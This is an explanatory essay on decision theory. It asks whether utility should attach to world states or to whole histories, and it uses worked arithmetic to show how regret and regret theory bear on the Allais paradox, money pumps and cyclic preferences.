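# Utility over histories or over world states: regret, the path to an outcome, and models of rational agents

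## What is a utility function, and what can it be a function of?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit with its beliefs and wants. The agent is usually a person, but the theory applies to anything that deliberates and acts. The central rule of its orthodox form, expected utility theory, is that when the results of a choice are uncertain, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is calculated from a utility function, which assigns a number to each way things might turn out, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more.

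The rule doesn't specify what receives a number. One woman loses $100 on a bet, and another loses $100 through a hole in her pocket. If utility depends only on how much money each has at the end of the day, the two losses get the same number. If utility depends on everything that led up to the loss, the bettor may count hers as worse, because she could have kept the money. Economists and philosophers have argued over cases like this since the early 1950s.

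### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is whatever a utility function assigns a number to, and a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. The term covers more than games of chance. In EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory*, a teaching page for economics students, the outcomes can be amounts of money, goods or events.

Suppose the bettor starts with $100. She can keep it, or stake it on one toss of a fair coin that leaves her with $300 on heads and nothing on tails. The bet is a lottery with probability 1/2 on $300 and 1/2 on $0. Keeping the money is also a lottery, a trivial one with probability 1 on $100. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

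EU(L) = Σₖ pₖ · u(Oₖ)

Here Oₖ is the k-th outcome, pₖ is its probability and u is the utility function.

The numbers come from the agent's own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a method that the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets utility 1, so u($0) = 0 and u($300) = 1. The utility of $100 is then the chance of winning $300 (and otherwise nothing) that the bettor finds exactly as good as $100 for certain. If that chance is 0.4, then u($100) = 0.4, which is less than the fair coin's expected utility of 0.5, so she should bet. A more cautious person might want a 0.7 chance before giving up a certain $100. For that person u($100) = 0.7, so by the same rule they should keep the money.

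The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, uses "utility" to cover everything that motivates an agent, including moral commitments, bodily cravings, love, terror and the wish to be a certain kind of person. Utility in this sense is not an amount of happiness, although until the early twentieth century most writers thought of utility as a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain.

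### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Why should anyone choose by weighted averages? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They began with preferences between lotteries and asked which patterns of preference amount to maximising expected utility. Write p ≿ q when the agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, and p ≻ q when it strictly prefers p. The mixture αp + (1 − α)r is the lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. In this notation, which follows Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, the four axioms are:

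- Completeness: for any p and q, either p ≿ q or q ≿ p. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then there are probabilities α and β, strictly between 0 and 1, such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.
- Independence: if p ≻ q, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ αq + (1 − α)r, for every lottery r and every α above 0 and up to 1.

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that an agent would refuse any chance of them, however small, for an ordinary gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people who think they would never risk death for $10 would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

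Independence is the most controversial of the four axioms. It requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed, in equal proportion, with a third. The mathematician Benja Fallenstein defends it with an example in *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012). Someone invites you to bet on a coin toss. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet wins $1. You prefer to bet on heads. Then you learn of a 3% chance that the organiser has left town, in which case you will probably get a book instead, whichever way you bet. This possibility is the third lottery. Its probability and outcomes are the same under both bets, so it gives you no reason to switch to tails. The argument persuades many people in the abstract, yet many of them violate the axiom in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published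 in 1953.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, for a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that p ≿ q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q). An agent that satisfies the axioms has preferences with the same structure as those of an agent that calculates expected utilities, even if it never calculates or represents any numbers itself.

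The utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. If u represents the preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The bettor's utilities of 0, 0.4 and 1 could also be 5, 9 and 15 (with a = 10 and b = 5). The fair coin then has an expected utility of 10, against 9 for keeping the money, so she still bets. Under every rescaling, the utility of $100 stays two fifths of the way from the utility of $0 to that of $300. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so the numbers don't show whether an outcome is good in itself, or whether one person wants it more than another does.

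Textbooks usually build two further assumptions into the set-up, where they are easy to miss. One is that the agent is indifferent between any two actions that give the same probability distribution over outcomes. Fallenstein calls this "not at all a mild assumption". The other is that the agent treats a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same final probabilities. For example, a bet that pays $300 if two fair coin tosses both land heads counts the same as one draw with a 1/4 chance of $300. If someone enjoys the suspense between the tosses, the theory leaves that enjoyment out unless it is included in the outcomes. The economist John Harsanyi notes in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare* (1987) that von Neumann and Morgenstern explicitly set aside the utility of gambling itself.

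### World states and histories

The theorem applies to any kind of outcome. The proof needs a set of distinct items and a preference relation over lotteries on that set, so the items can be holiday destinations, sums of money or whole universes.

For the bettor, the two candidates for outcomes that matter most are world states and histories. A world state is how the world is at one moment. A history is the whole sequence of past, present and future states, choices and chance events. The theorem formally allows either as outcomes, and it gives a utility function over whichever is chosen.

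However, defining utility over world states is a stronger assumption than defining it over histories. Any utility function over states can be turned into one over histories by giving each history the utility of its final state, but the reverse does not work in general. If the final state is described by how much money each woman has, the lost bet and the hole in the pocket end in the same state, so a function over histories can rank one below the other but a function over states cannot. Defining utility over states therefore requires the agent to be indifferent between any two histories that end in the same state, which is not one of the four axioms. There may be good reasons to accept this condition, but they have to come from outside the theorem.

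Utility over states differs less from utility over histories when the description of the state is detailed. A complete description of the world at the end of the day includes the bettor's memory of the bet and the entry in the casino's books, neither of which exists in the case of the torn pocket. Restricting utility to states makes a difference when the description is coarse or when no trace of the past survives. Designers of artificial agents deliberately add a record of the past to the state for this reason.

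One can also assign a utility to each stage of a history and add these up, an approach that Schwarz's *Aggregating utility across time* (2024) notes is popular in AI. It can represent a chess player who values a surprising 38th move as well as the win. But it goes wrong when a choice affects how many stages there will be. A life of eleven stages worth 1 each totals 11, which is better than a life of one stage worth 10. Subtracting 2 from every stage should make no difference if the zero point carries no information, but it reverses the ranking, giving the long life −11 and the short one 8. Schwarz also rejects the view that a game's utility depends only on its final result, because a player might care how the game went. He treats the entire sequence of stages as the outcome, without assuming that its utility divides into a part for each stage.

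In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Emily finds a red mug and a blue mug equally attractive and buys the red one more or less at random. A little later, she turns down an offer of £1 to swap it for the blue one. Economists often make utility a function of the goods a person owns. On that assumption Emily is inconsistent, because she should prefer the blue mug plus £1 to the red mug alone. If outcomes also include what she gave up, she is consistent, because she cares about changes to her possessions as well as the possessions themselves.

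In Fallenstein's general definition, an outcome is a complete history of the world, past, present and future, without the information that doesn't matter to the agent's terminal values (the things it wants for their own sake). For nearly everyone, this leaves out the exact arrangement of atoms in the sun. The fact that the bettor staked the $100 herself is part of the outcome only if she cares about it.

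### Three meanings of "the path"

Someone who complains that a utility function ignores how the bettor lost her money could mean several things.

The complaint may be about events on the way to the outcome: the coin spun, it fell tails, and the cashier took the stake. These events are all part of a history.

A utility function may instead depend on what the agent did and believed. The bettor chose to bet, she thought the coin was fair, and perhaps she ignored a friend's warning. Her choice belongs to the history as defined above, but a record of only coins and payments would omit her reasons and beliefs. Fallenstein is willing to include them. In one example from the essay, a parent has one old car and two children, and would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets it. The parent's belief that each child had a 50% chance is a fact about the world, so it can be part of the outcome.

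A harder question is whether a utility function may depend on who performed an act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who want decision theory to accommodate duties let an outcome record that the deciding agent lied, as distinct from someone else lying. Amartya Sen was an early contributor to that discussion. Fallenstein objects to preferences that refer to whichever agent is in control. Two agents with otherwise identical goals would come into conflict if each gave special weight to its own acts, and Fallenstein concludes that they would not be steering the world in the same direction. The bettor avoids this objection if she wants people in general not to lose money through their own gambles, but not if she cares only that the person now deciding doesn't.

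Finally, the complaint may be about what would have happened had the agent chosen otherwise. If the bettor had kept her $100, she would still have it. Her keeping it is not an event in the history, but we can infer the result from the history, which includes the money and the rules of the bet. But if she had chosen between two coins and nobody had tossed the one she rejected, nothing in the history would determine how that coin would have landed.

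Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) argue in *Counterfactual Desirability* that unrealised possibilities can affect how good or bad the actual result is. In one example, a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal need and equal rights to it, and the patient who does not get it dies. They suggest that most people find this less bad if the hospital held a fair lottery than if it simply gave the kidney to one of the two, because the patient who died would have lived had the lottery gone differently. The dead patient feels nothing either way, so the patient's feelings about the result cannot explain the difference. The opposing view, which they call ethical actualism, is that only the actual world matters. The philosopher John Broome gave it some support when he asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does.

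Stefánsson (2016) argues in *Desirability of Conditionals* that the desirability of a counterfactual does not, in general, reduce to the desirability of factual propositions. If so, we can't always replace a claim about what would have happened with a fact about what did happen. A utility function that depends on unchosen alternatives may therefore need outcomes that contain more than a history of events.

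Koch and colleagues use outcomes of this kind in their example of a doctor who must choose between a standard treatment and an experimental drug. They write the utility as ũ(d; y₀, y₁), where d is the chosen treatment, y₀ is the patient's result under the standard treatment and y₁ is the result under the drug. Only one of the two results occurs. The doctor can then count it as worse to kill a patient who would have lived than to fail to save one who would have died. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to these enlarged outcomes without change. Koch and colleagues need a fifth axiom to get back to a utility that depends only on the chosen treatment and its actual result. This axiom requires the doctor to be indifferent between any two prospects with the same treatment, patient characteristics and probabilities of actual results, whatever the other treatment would have done.

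Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil argued in 2025 that utilities of this kind are incoherent because they violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Koch and colleagues agree that violations can appear if one looks only at preferences over actual results, but they show that the same preferences satisfy the axioms over the enlarged outcomes.

### Regret, disappointment and the money pump

The bettor's four possible results show how regret differs from disappointment.

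| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| She bets | $300 | $0 |
| She keeps the money | $100 | $100 |

Suppose she bets and the coin lands tails. Regret is the loss she feels when she compares what she got with what another choice would have given her, which here means comparing $0 with $100 in the tails column. Disappointment is the loss she feels when she compares what she got with what the same choice could have given her with better luck, which means comparing $0 with $300 in the top row. She can feel both after one lost bet. The woman with the torn pocket may be disappointed, but she has little to regret unless she blames one of her own decisions.

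Psychologists find that people experience regret and disappointment differently. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) reviews a study in which participants recalled an occasion of intense regret or intense disappointment and rated it on nine-point scales. Those who recalled regret felt more strongly that they should have known better (7.32 against 5.75), while those who recalled disappointment felt more powerless (7.08 against 5.84).

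A history of the bettor's day can include her feeling of regret, because the feeling is itself an event. But the feeling comes from comparing what happened with a choice she never made. A theory can therefore assign the lost bet a lower utility because losing hurts. It can also do so because she could have kept the $100, whether or not she thinks about it.

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain. Suppose the bettor prefers the bet to $100 in cash, prefers a raffle ticket to the bet, and prefers the cash to the raffle ticket by enough to pay $1 for the exchange. She starts with $100, swaps it for the bet, swaps the bet for the ticket, and hands over the ticket and $1 to get her cash back. She now has $99 and has played neither gamble. Many decision theorists take such losses as proof that preferences should be transitive. This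 argument depends on treating cash she has never traded and cash she has bought back as the same outcome. If outcomes are histories, the two can be different outcomes, and then her three preferences need not be circular.

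## Can regret make the usual Allais choices consistent?

If outcomes are histories, preferences that look circular may not be. Describing outcomes this way may also make the usual Allais choices, the best-known violation of the independence axiom, consistent with that axiom. Someone who turns down a sure gain, gambles and loses ends up without the money and knows she could have had it. If knowing this makes losing worse, the choices may be consistent. Whether they are depends on what she finds out about the option she rejected.

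### The four gambles

In *The Allais Paradox* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky restates the problem with numbers that simplify the arithmetic. A person chooses between 1A and 1B and, separately, between 2A and 2B. Anyone who doesn't win gets nothing.

| Option | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | $24,000 | certain |
| 1B | $27,000 | 33/34 (about 97%) |
| 2A | $24,000 | 34% |
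| 2B | $27,000 | 33% |

Yudkowsky reports that most people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. Each preference seems sensible. 1A removes all risk in exchange for a slightly smaller prize, while 2B adds $3,000 to the prize and lowers the chance of winning by only one percentage point.

No utility function over money alone yields both preferences. Write u(24) for the utility of $24,000, and so on. Anyone who prefers 1A to 1B must have

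u(24) > (33/34)·u(27) + (1/34)·u(0)

Multiplying both sides by 0.34 and then adding 0.66·u(0) to each gives

0.34·u(24) + 0.66·u(0) > 0.33·u(27) + 0.67·u(0)

The left side is the expected utility of 2A and the right side is that of 2B, so a person who prefers 1A should also prefer 2A. The derivation works for any u, so the usual choices remain inconsistent even if an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many.

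The usual choices violate the independence axiom. 2A is a 34% chance of playing 1A, and 2B is a 34% chance of playing 1B. The other 66% gives nothing in both cases, so under the axiom it should not affect the preference.

Either preference can be reasonable without the other. In a follow-up essay, *Allais Malaise* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines someone who needs $24,000 for a life-saving operation and has little use for another $3,000. She should take 1A and 2A. Someone with a million dollars in the bank should take 1B and 2B.

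### What Allais meant to show

In *The Allais paradox* (2018), a history of the problem, Philippe Mongin argues that Allais wanted to show that a rational person may violate expected utility theory. Textbooks usually present the problem instead as evidence that the theory describes people badly.

At a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, the economist Paul Samuelson and the statistician Leonard Savage led a largely American group that defended expected utility, and Allais led a small French group that opposed it. They disagreed about whether a rational person should follow the theory. They hardly disagreed about how people actually behave, and Samuelson told the conference that the theory did little to explain real behaviour. On the fringes of the conference, Allais put one or more choice problems to Savage, whose answers violated expected utility.

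Allais's own version, in millions of French francs, offers a choice between 100 for certain and a lottery that pays 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. It then offers a choice between an 11% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 500. Allais claimed that a very prudent person would take the certain 100 and then the 10% chance of 500. The two pairs differ only in the 89% chance that both options share, which pays 100 in the first pair and nothing in the second. Yudkowsky's version instead forms the second pair by multiplying both chances of winning in the first by 0.34. Decision theorists call this the common ratio form, and Mongin reports that it produces clearly more violations in experiments than Allais's form.

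Yudkowsky writes that a majority of people make both of the usual choices when asked about both pairs. This is true of the best-known experiment, published by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979. They used chances of 33% and 34% in the second pair, and 61% of their subjects made both usual choices. But that was the highest rate among five early studies, most of which found rates between 27% and 42%. Allais polled 101 people in 1952, and 46% of them violated the theory.

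Allais gave two reasons for the choices and didn't mention regret in either. The first is that a prudent person values the security of a guaranteed fortune, but once both options are risky, she may as well go for the larger prize. The second is that the chances in a lottery complement each other, so one can't value them separately. An 11% chance of 100 million francs has a different value when the other 89% also pays 100 million than when it pays nothing. The independence axiom rules out this dependence.

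Mongin judges that these reasons protect the Allais choices from the charge of irrationality but don't show that the opposite choices are irrational. Allais hoped to go further by looking at what reflective people choose, which he called the "experimental definition of rationality". Paul Slovic and Tversky tried something like this in 1974, with mixed results. They gave subjects an argument against the choices they had just made and then let them choose again. In the final round, 17 of 29 made the Allais choices. A different group rated the arguments before choosing, and tended to favour Allais's reasoning, but their choices clearly followed expected utility.

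It is also not certain which assumption the choices violate. The derivation treats a 34% chance of getting a 33/34 chance of winning as equal to a 33% chance of winning. A person who rejects that step could make the Allais choices without giving up independence, and Mongin notes that the standard experiments can't separate the two explanations. Most decision theorists have nevertheless blamed independence.

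### Adding a penalty for regret

Both assumptions can be kept if regret counts as part of the outcome. The decision theorist David Bell proposed this in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982). Bell suggests that expected utility theory only appears to fail because describing outcomes by money alone leaves out regret. A person who is willing to give up some money to avoid regret will make some of the choices that theorists had found paradoxical. Bell thinks that including regret in the theory improves its predictions of behaviour and may make its advice more convincing.

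A small calculation shows how this could work. Set u(0) = 0, u(24) = 1 and u(27) = 1.05. Without regret, 1B is worth (33/34) × 1.05, or about 1.019, so it beats 1A. Now subtract a penalty r whenever the person ends up with nothing and knows that the option she rejected would have paid. The loser of 1B always knows this, because 1A was certain to pay. The value of 1B becomes

(33/34) × 1.05 − r/34

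This is less than 1 when r is greater than 0.65.

In the second pair, 2A is worth 0.34, and 2B is worth 0.33 × 1.05 = 0.3465, provided that a person who loses 2B never learns whether 2A would have won. So if r is above 0.65, she prefers 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. She maximises expected utility in both choices, and her outcomes distinguish having no money with regret from having no money without it.

One commenter on *The Allais Paradox* gives the same explanation without the algebra. People who take 1B and lose know they would have won with 1A, whereas people who take 2B and lose can tell themselves they would probably have lost anyway.

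A penalty of 0.65 is large, because it means the regret takes away almost two thirds as much utility as $24,000 would have added. The penalty r must exceed 33·u(27) − 34, so its required size depends heavily on how much the person values the extra $3,000. If u(27) is 1.04, a penalty above 0.32 is enough. If utility is proportional to money, u(27) is 1.125 and the penalty must be more than 3.125, over three times the utility of $24,000. If u(27) is below about 1.03, the person prefers 1A and 2A even without regret. Regret of a believable size therefore explains the usual choices only for people whose u(27) is slightly above 1.03.

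Some commenters describe embarrassment in front of others rather than private regret. One would take 1A to avoid having to explain to people how he lost $24,000 on a gamble. Another weighs a 1/34 chance of having to explain such a loss against the roughly $2,200 by which 1B's average payout exceeds 1A's. The arithmetic is the same as for regret, with r standing for embarrassment. The first commenter also predicts that people would be much more likely to choose 1B if the prizes were $24 and $27. This follows from the model only if the pain of losing shrinks faster than the value of the prize.

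### What the loser of 2B finds out

The calculation assumed that the loser of 2B stays ignorant. Suppose instead that she watches a single draw from 100 numbered tickets, which settles both 2A and 2B:

| Ticket | 2A pays | 2B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 33 | $24,000 | $27,000 |
| 34 | $24,000 | nothing |
| 35 to 100 | nothing | nothing |

The chances are the same as before. But if she chooses 2B and ticket 34 comes up, she knows that 2A would have paid, just as the loser of 1B knows that 1A would have. The penalty now applies with probability 0.01, so 2B is worth 0.3465 − 0.01r. This falls below 0.34 when r exceeds 0.65, the same threshold as in the first pair. A person who regrets enough to prefer 1A will therefore also prefer 2A, so the reversal disappears.

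The two thresholds are equal because of the independence axiom. Once outcomes include regret, getting nothing with regret and getting nothing without it are different outcomes. 2A is a 34% chance of 1A and otherwise nothing without regret. 2B is a 34% chance of 1B, including its chance of regret, and otherwise nothing without regret. The axiom applies to these outcomes as it did to sums of money, so the preference between 2A and 2B must match the preference between 1A and 1B. The same is true of Allais's original gambles in francs if a single draw from 100 tickets determines the result of both options in each pair. In each pair, exactly one ticket leaves the gambler with nothing when the other option would have paid 100 million.

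Using separate draws doesn't restore the reversal if the person sees both results. She regrets choosing 2B when it loses and 2A wins, which has probability 0.67 × 0.34 = 0.2278. But she also regrets choosing 2A when it loses and 2B wins, which has probability 0.66 × 0.33 = 0.2178. The difference is still 0.01, so the threshold is still 0.65. This assumes the penalty has one fixed size. If missing $27,000 hurts more than missing $24,000, the way the draws are linked matters, and the formal theories of regret take this into account.

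Yudkowsky's illustration has the same structure as the single visible draw. He rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends with no prize if it shows more than 34. Otherwise the prize depends on a switch. On setting A he pays $24,000. On setting B he rolls a 34-sided die and pays $27,000 unless it shows 34. A player who loses on the second roll knows that she would have won $24,000 on setting A. If her r is above 0.65, she wants setting A before the first roll and still wants it afterwards. Yudkowsky uses the game to take a penny from someone with the usual Allais preferences for each change of the switch, but this player has no reason to pay for any change.

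There is another way to understand the penalty, on which the reversal survives even a visible draw. Perhaps what hurts is having refused a certainty. The loser of 1B turned down guaranteed money, while the holder of ticket 34 turned down only a 34% chance. Someone with this attitude pays no penalty for losing 2B, whatever she learns afterwards. For r above 0.65, the two kinds of penalty lead to different choices in the second pair:

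| | Penalty for knowing that the other option would have paid | Penalty for losing after refusing a certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Loser of 2B learns nothing about 2A | chooses 2B | chooses 2B |
| One visible draw settles 2A and 2B | chooses 2A | chooses 2B |

The penalty for refusing a certainty is closer to Allais's own appeal to security. It also makes some sense as self-blame, because a person who refused 1A and won nothing could have guaranteed herself a prize, whereas neither 2A nor 2B guarantees one.

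But this attitude gives a lot of weight to the last step to certainty. Yudkowsky argues in *Allais Malaise* that one percentage point is worth the same wherever it falls. Suppose you are dying of thirst and have one dollar. One vending machine charges 90 cents for a guaranteed drink, and another charges 75 cents for a 99% chance of one. By his argument, you should pay the extra 15 cents, and you should also pay it if the chances were 75% and 74%. One commenter on *The Allais Paradox* asks whether "certainty" means a probability of exactly 1 or something like 0.999. If it means exactly 1, a tiny risk that the organiser won't pay would remove the whole advantage of 1A. If it means something less, a defender of this attitude has to explain how the advantage fades as the probability falls.

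### Whether avoiding regret is a good reason

Several readers told Yudkowsky that he had left something out of the outcomes. One argued that how a person came by the money matters as well as the amount. Another added a term for the utility of certainty to 1A's side of the inequality, which removes the contradiction. With the utilities used above, a term of 0.02 would be enough.

In a second essay, *Zut Allais!*, Yudkowsky (2008) objected that one cannot assign a utility to a probability of 1. Nick Tarleton, a commenter, replied that the readers probably meant the feeling of certainty. That reply answers the formal objection, since an outcome can include a feeling. An outcome can also include a record that the person refused a sure $24,000.

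Yudkowsky's main answer, in *Allais Malaise*, is about what is worth wanting. He accepts that if you care most about feeling good about your decision, any decision that feels good is the right one. But he thinks people who say different routes to the same outcome "matter emotionally" are valuing the brain's habitual way of choosing, whether or not it works. He adds that running in circles because of reversed preferences might feel good too, and that anyone who cares more about winning should use decision theory.

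He had made a similar point in *Zut Allais!* by replacing the dollars with human lives. One commenter there thought this was effective because it makes people uncomfortable about choosing wrongly for the sake of a state of mind. In the model, the chooser's regret becomes very small compared with 24,000 lives, so the penalty r is far below 0.65. Regret then can't justify choosing 1A over 1B unless the extra lives count for almost nothing.

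Commenters on *Allais Malaise* replied that avoiding the feeling is a legitimate aim. One wrote that missing out on a large, certain gain is very unpleasant, so people "rationally pay to avoid that emotional response". Another complained that Yudkowsky treated his own view of what matters as the only alternative to "anything goes". People who care about different things can still choose well or badly by their own standards.

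The commenters are right that regret can make the usual Allais choices consistent, because expected utility theory places no limit on what a person may care about. Yudkowsky concedes this when he allows that someone might care most about how a decision feels. His stronger point is that some of these feelings may come from a mistake. A commenter on the first essay argued that if a false view of the situation causes stress, the rational response is to correct the view. Someone who is sure she chose well has no reason to feel bad when she loses. How much this matters depends on whether people can change how they feel. If a little reflection would remove the regret, avoiding it is not worth giving up an average of $2,200. If the regret would come anyway, it is a real drawback of choosing 1B and belongs in the calculation.

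Regret also can't justify every inconsistency of this kind. In another example from *Zut Allais!*, people choose between $400 for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of $500 and a 20% chance of $300. They usually take the $400. But if they first imagine being $500 richer and then choose between losing $100 for certain and a 20% chance of losing $200, they usually take the risk. The final sums and their probabilities are the same under both descriptions. The comparison with the rejected option is also the same, since an unlucky gambler ends up with $300 when she could have had $400. A regret penalty that depends only on that comparison can't make her choice change with the description.

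Yudkowsky found another reason for valuing certainty more convincing than regret, which is that people can prepare for events they know will happen. In a comment under *Allais Malaise*, he called this "by far the strongest argument" for treating the Allais choices as rational. If you know that you will receive $24,000 in five years, you can borrow $18,000 today at 6% interest and be confident of repaying it. With 1B there would be a small chance that you couldn't repay, and with 2A or 2B the loan would probably be reckless. The certain prize is useful before it arrives, so a person who plans ahead might reasonably choose 1A and 2B. The argument applies only if the money comes late enough for the winner to make plans with it.

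## How is regret written into a formal theory of choice?

The penalty r was fixed, but in regret theory the strength of regret depends on how much better the rejected option would have been. Bell and, independently, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published versions of the theory in 1982. The mathematician Peter Fishburn published a closely related theory the same year.

### Building the rule

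The theory starts from a utility with no regret in it. Loomes and Sugden call c(x) the choiceless utility of a payoff x, meaning the utility a person would get from x if it came to her without her having chosen it. If she gets x when the rejected option would have paid y, her total utility is

m(x, y) = c(x) + R(c(x) − c(y))

The function R adds regret or rejoicing. It is zero when the two payoffs are equally good, negative when the rejected option would have been better, and positive when it would have been worse.

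To compare two options A and B, she lists the ways the chance events could turn out. Economists call these "states", but "cases" avoids confusion with world states. In case i, which has probability pᵢ, A pays aᵢ and B pays bᵢ. Choosing A gives her an expected utility of Σ pᵢ·m(aᵢ, bᵢ), and choosing B gives her Σ pᵢ·m(bᵢ, aᵢ). Subtracting one from the other leads to the rule that she chooses A over B when

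Σᵢ pᵢ · Q(c(aᵢ) − c(bᵢ)) > 0, where Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d)

Q(d) is the net advantage of having chosen A when A's payoff is better by d. It includes the extra payoff, the rejoicing she feels, and the regret she would have felt if she had chosen B. Swapping the options reverses the sign, so Q(−d) = −Q(d). Multiplying Q by a positive constant doesn't change any choice, so only the relative sizes of its values matter.

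Strong regret does not by itself change what a person chooses. Suppose she feels no rejoicing, and her regret is k times the gap between the two payoffs. Then Q(d) = (1 + k)·d, so however large k is, she compares options by their expected values of c, as an expected utility maximiser would.

Choices differ from those of expected utility theory only if Q is not a straight line. Regret theorists assume that one large gap counts for more than two smaller gaps that add up to it, so that Q(d + e) > Q(d) + Q(e) for any positive d and e. This assumption, which they call regret aversion, holds whenever Q is convex for gains, meaning that Q gets steeper as the gap grows. Widening a gap from d to d + e then adds more to Q than widening it from 0 to e, and since Q(0) = 0, the inequality follows. For negative gaps Q is the mirror image. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007) explain in *A Quantitative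 Measurement of Regret Theory* that Q is convex in this sense when R is concave but becomes less so as d rises, so that R curves more sharply for regret than for rejoicing.

Bleichrodt and colleagues show how to recover both Q and c, the utility of a payoff that nobody chose, from choices alone. They ask a person to choose between a one-in-three chance of €200 and otherwise €100, and a one-in-three chance of a larger sum and otherwise €40. They adjust the larger sum until she is indifferent, and call it x₁. Then they replace €200 with x₁ and find x₂ in the same way. Each increase makes up for the same drop from €100 to €40, so the steps from €200 to x₁ and from x₁ to x₂ must be equal in choiceless utility.

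The next stage measures Q. One option pays €200 with probability p and x₁ otherwise, and the other pays x₂ with probability p and €200 otherwise. If the person is indifferent between them, then p·Q(two steps) = (1 − p)·Q(one step). If Q is linear, p must be 1/3. If p is 0.3, the double step counts 2.33 times as much as the single one, which is evidence of regret aversion. Most of the 82 students who took part had a convex Q.

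### The Allais choices with and without a shared draw

Only three values of Q matter for Yudkowsky's gambles. Let Q be 1 for $24,000 against nothing, 0.02 for $27,000 against $24,000, and 1.07 for $27,000 against nothing. These values satisfy regret aversion because 1.07 is more than 1 + 0.02. A convex Q can produce them from the utilities 0, 1 and 1.05 used in the calculation with r.

In the first pair, 1A is better by 1 with probability 1/34 and worse by 0.02 with probability 33/34. Its score is 1/34 − (33/34) × 0.02 = +0.0100, so the person chooses 1A.

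If separate draws decide 2A and 2B, four cases are possible:

| Case | Probability | Q for 2A over 2B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both win | 0.1122 | −0.02 | −0.00224 |
| Only 2A wins | 0.2278 | +1 | +0.22780 |
| Only 2B wins | 0.2178 | −1.07 | −0.23305 |
| Neither wins | 0.4422 | 0 | 0 |

The total is −0.0075, so she chooses 2B and makes the usual Allais choices. The decisive case is the one where only 2B wins, because choosing 2A would then leave her with nothing when she could have had $27,000. Choosing 1A in the first pair cannot leave her with nothing, since it always pays.

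This case can't occur when both gambles share one draw. 2A is better by 1 on ticket 34 and worse by 0.02 on tickets 1 to 33, so its score is 0.01 − 0.33 × 0.02 = +0.0034. She now chooses 2A, although each gamble's chances of winning are unchanged.

The fixed penalty r could not produce the reversal when she saw two separate draws, because it makes the value of Q for $27,000 against nothing exactly the sum of the other two values. That sum is 1.02 here, which would give 2A a score of +0.0034 with separate draws as well. The reversal requires a value above about 1.036.

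Fishburn's theory, called skew-symmetric bilinear utility, gives a different result for the shared draw. It defines preferences over probability distributions, so it treats shared and separate draws alike. In effect it always uses the four-case table, and the person chooses 2B either way.

The idea of regret was already in economics by then. Gollier (2016), in *Aversion to risk of regret and preference for positively skewed risks*, traces it to Savage, who in 1951 discussed a rule that uses no probabilities. The rule finds the largest amount by which each option could fall short of the other, and selects the option for which this amount is smallest. 1A can fall short by at most $3,000 and 1B by $24,000, so the rule selects 1A. With separate draws, 2A can fall short by $27,000 and 2B by only $24,000, so it selects 2B. With a shared draw, 2A can fall short by only $3,000, so it selects 2A.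 These are the same three choices as in regret theory. Gollier treats Savage's rule as the extreme case in which aversion to the risk of regret is infinite.

Regret can favour risk as well as caution. In Gollier's example, a $1 ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million. Someone who buys it will almost certainly regret losing $1, while someone who declines has a tiny chance of regretting a missed gain of $999,999. The bet is fair on average, so a person who values money in proportion to its amount and has a linear Q is indifferent. If her Q is convex, the larger regret gets extra weight and she buys the ticket. For the same reason, she would pay $1 to insure against a one-in-a-million loss of $1 million. Expected utility theory has trouble explaining why one person would do both, since buying the ticket seems to require a taste for risk and buying the insurance a dislike of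 it.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Because the rule compares two options case by case, it can lead to preferences that have no top. Suppose three cases are equally likely, and the payoffs below are already in units of choiceless utility:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Let Q(d) = d³, which is convex for gains. A is worse than B by 1 in each of the first two cases and better by 2 in the third. Its score against B is (−1 − 1 + 8)/3 = +2, so A beats B. The gaps between B and C are −1, 2 and −1, so B beats C by the same margin. The gaps between C and A are 2, −1 and −1, so C beats A.

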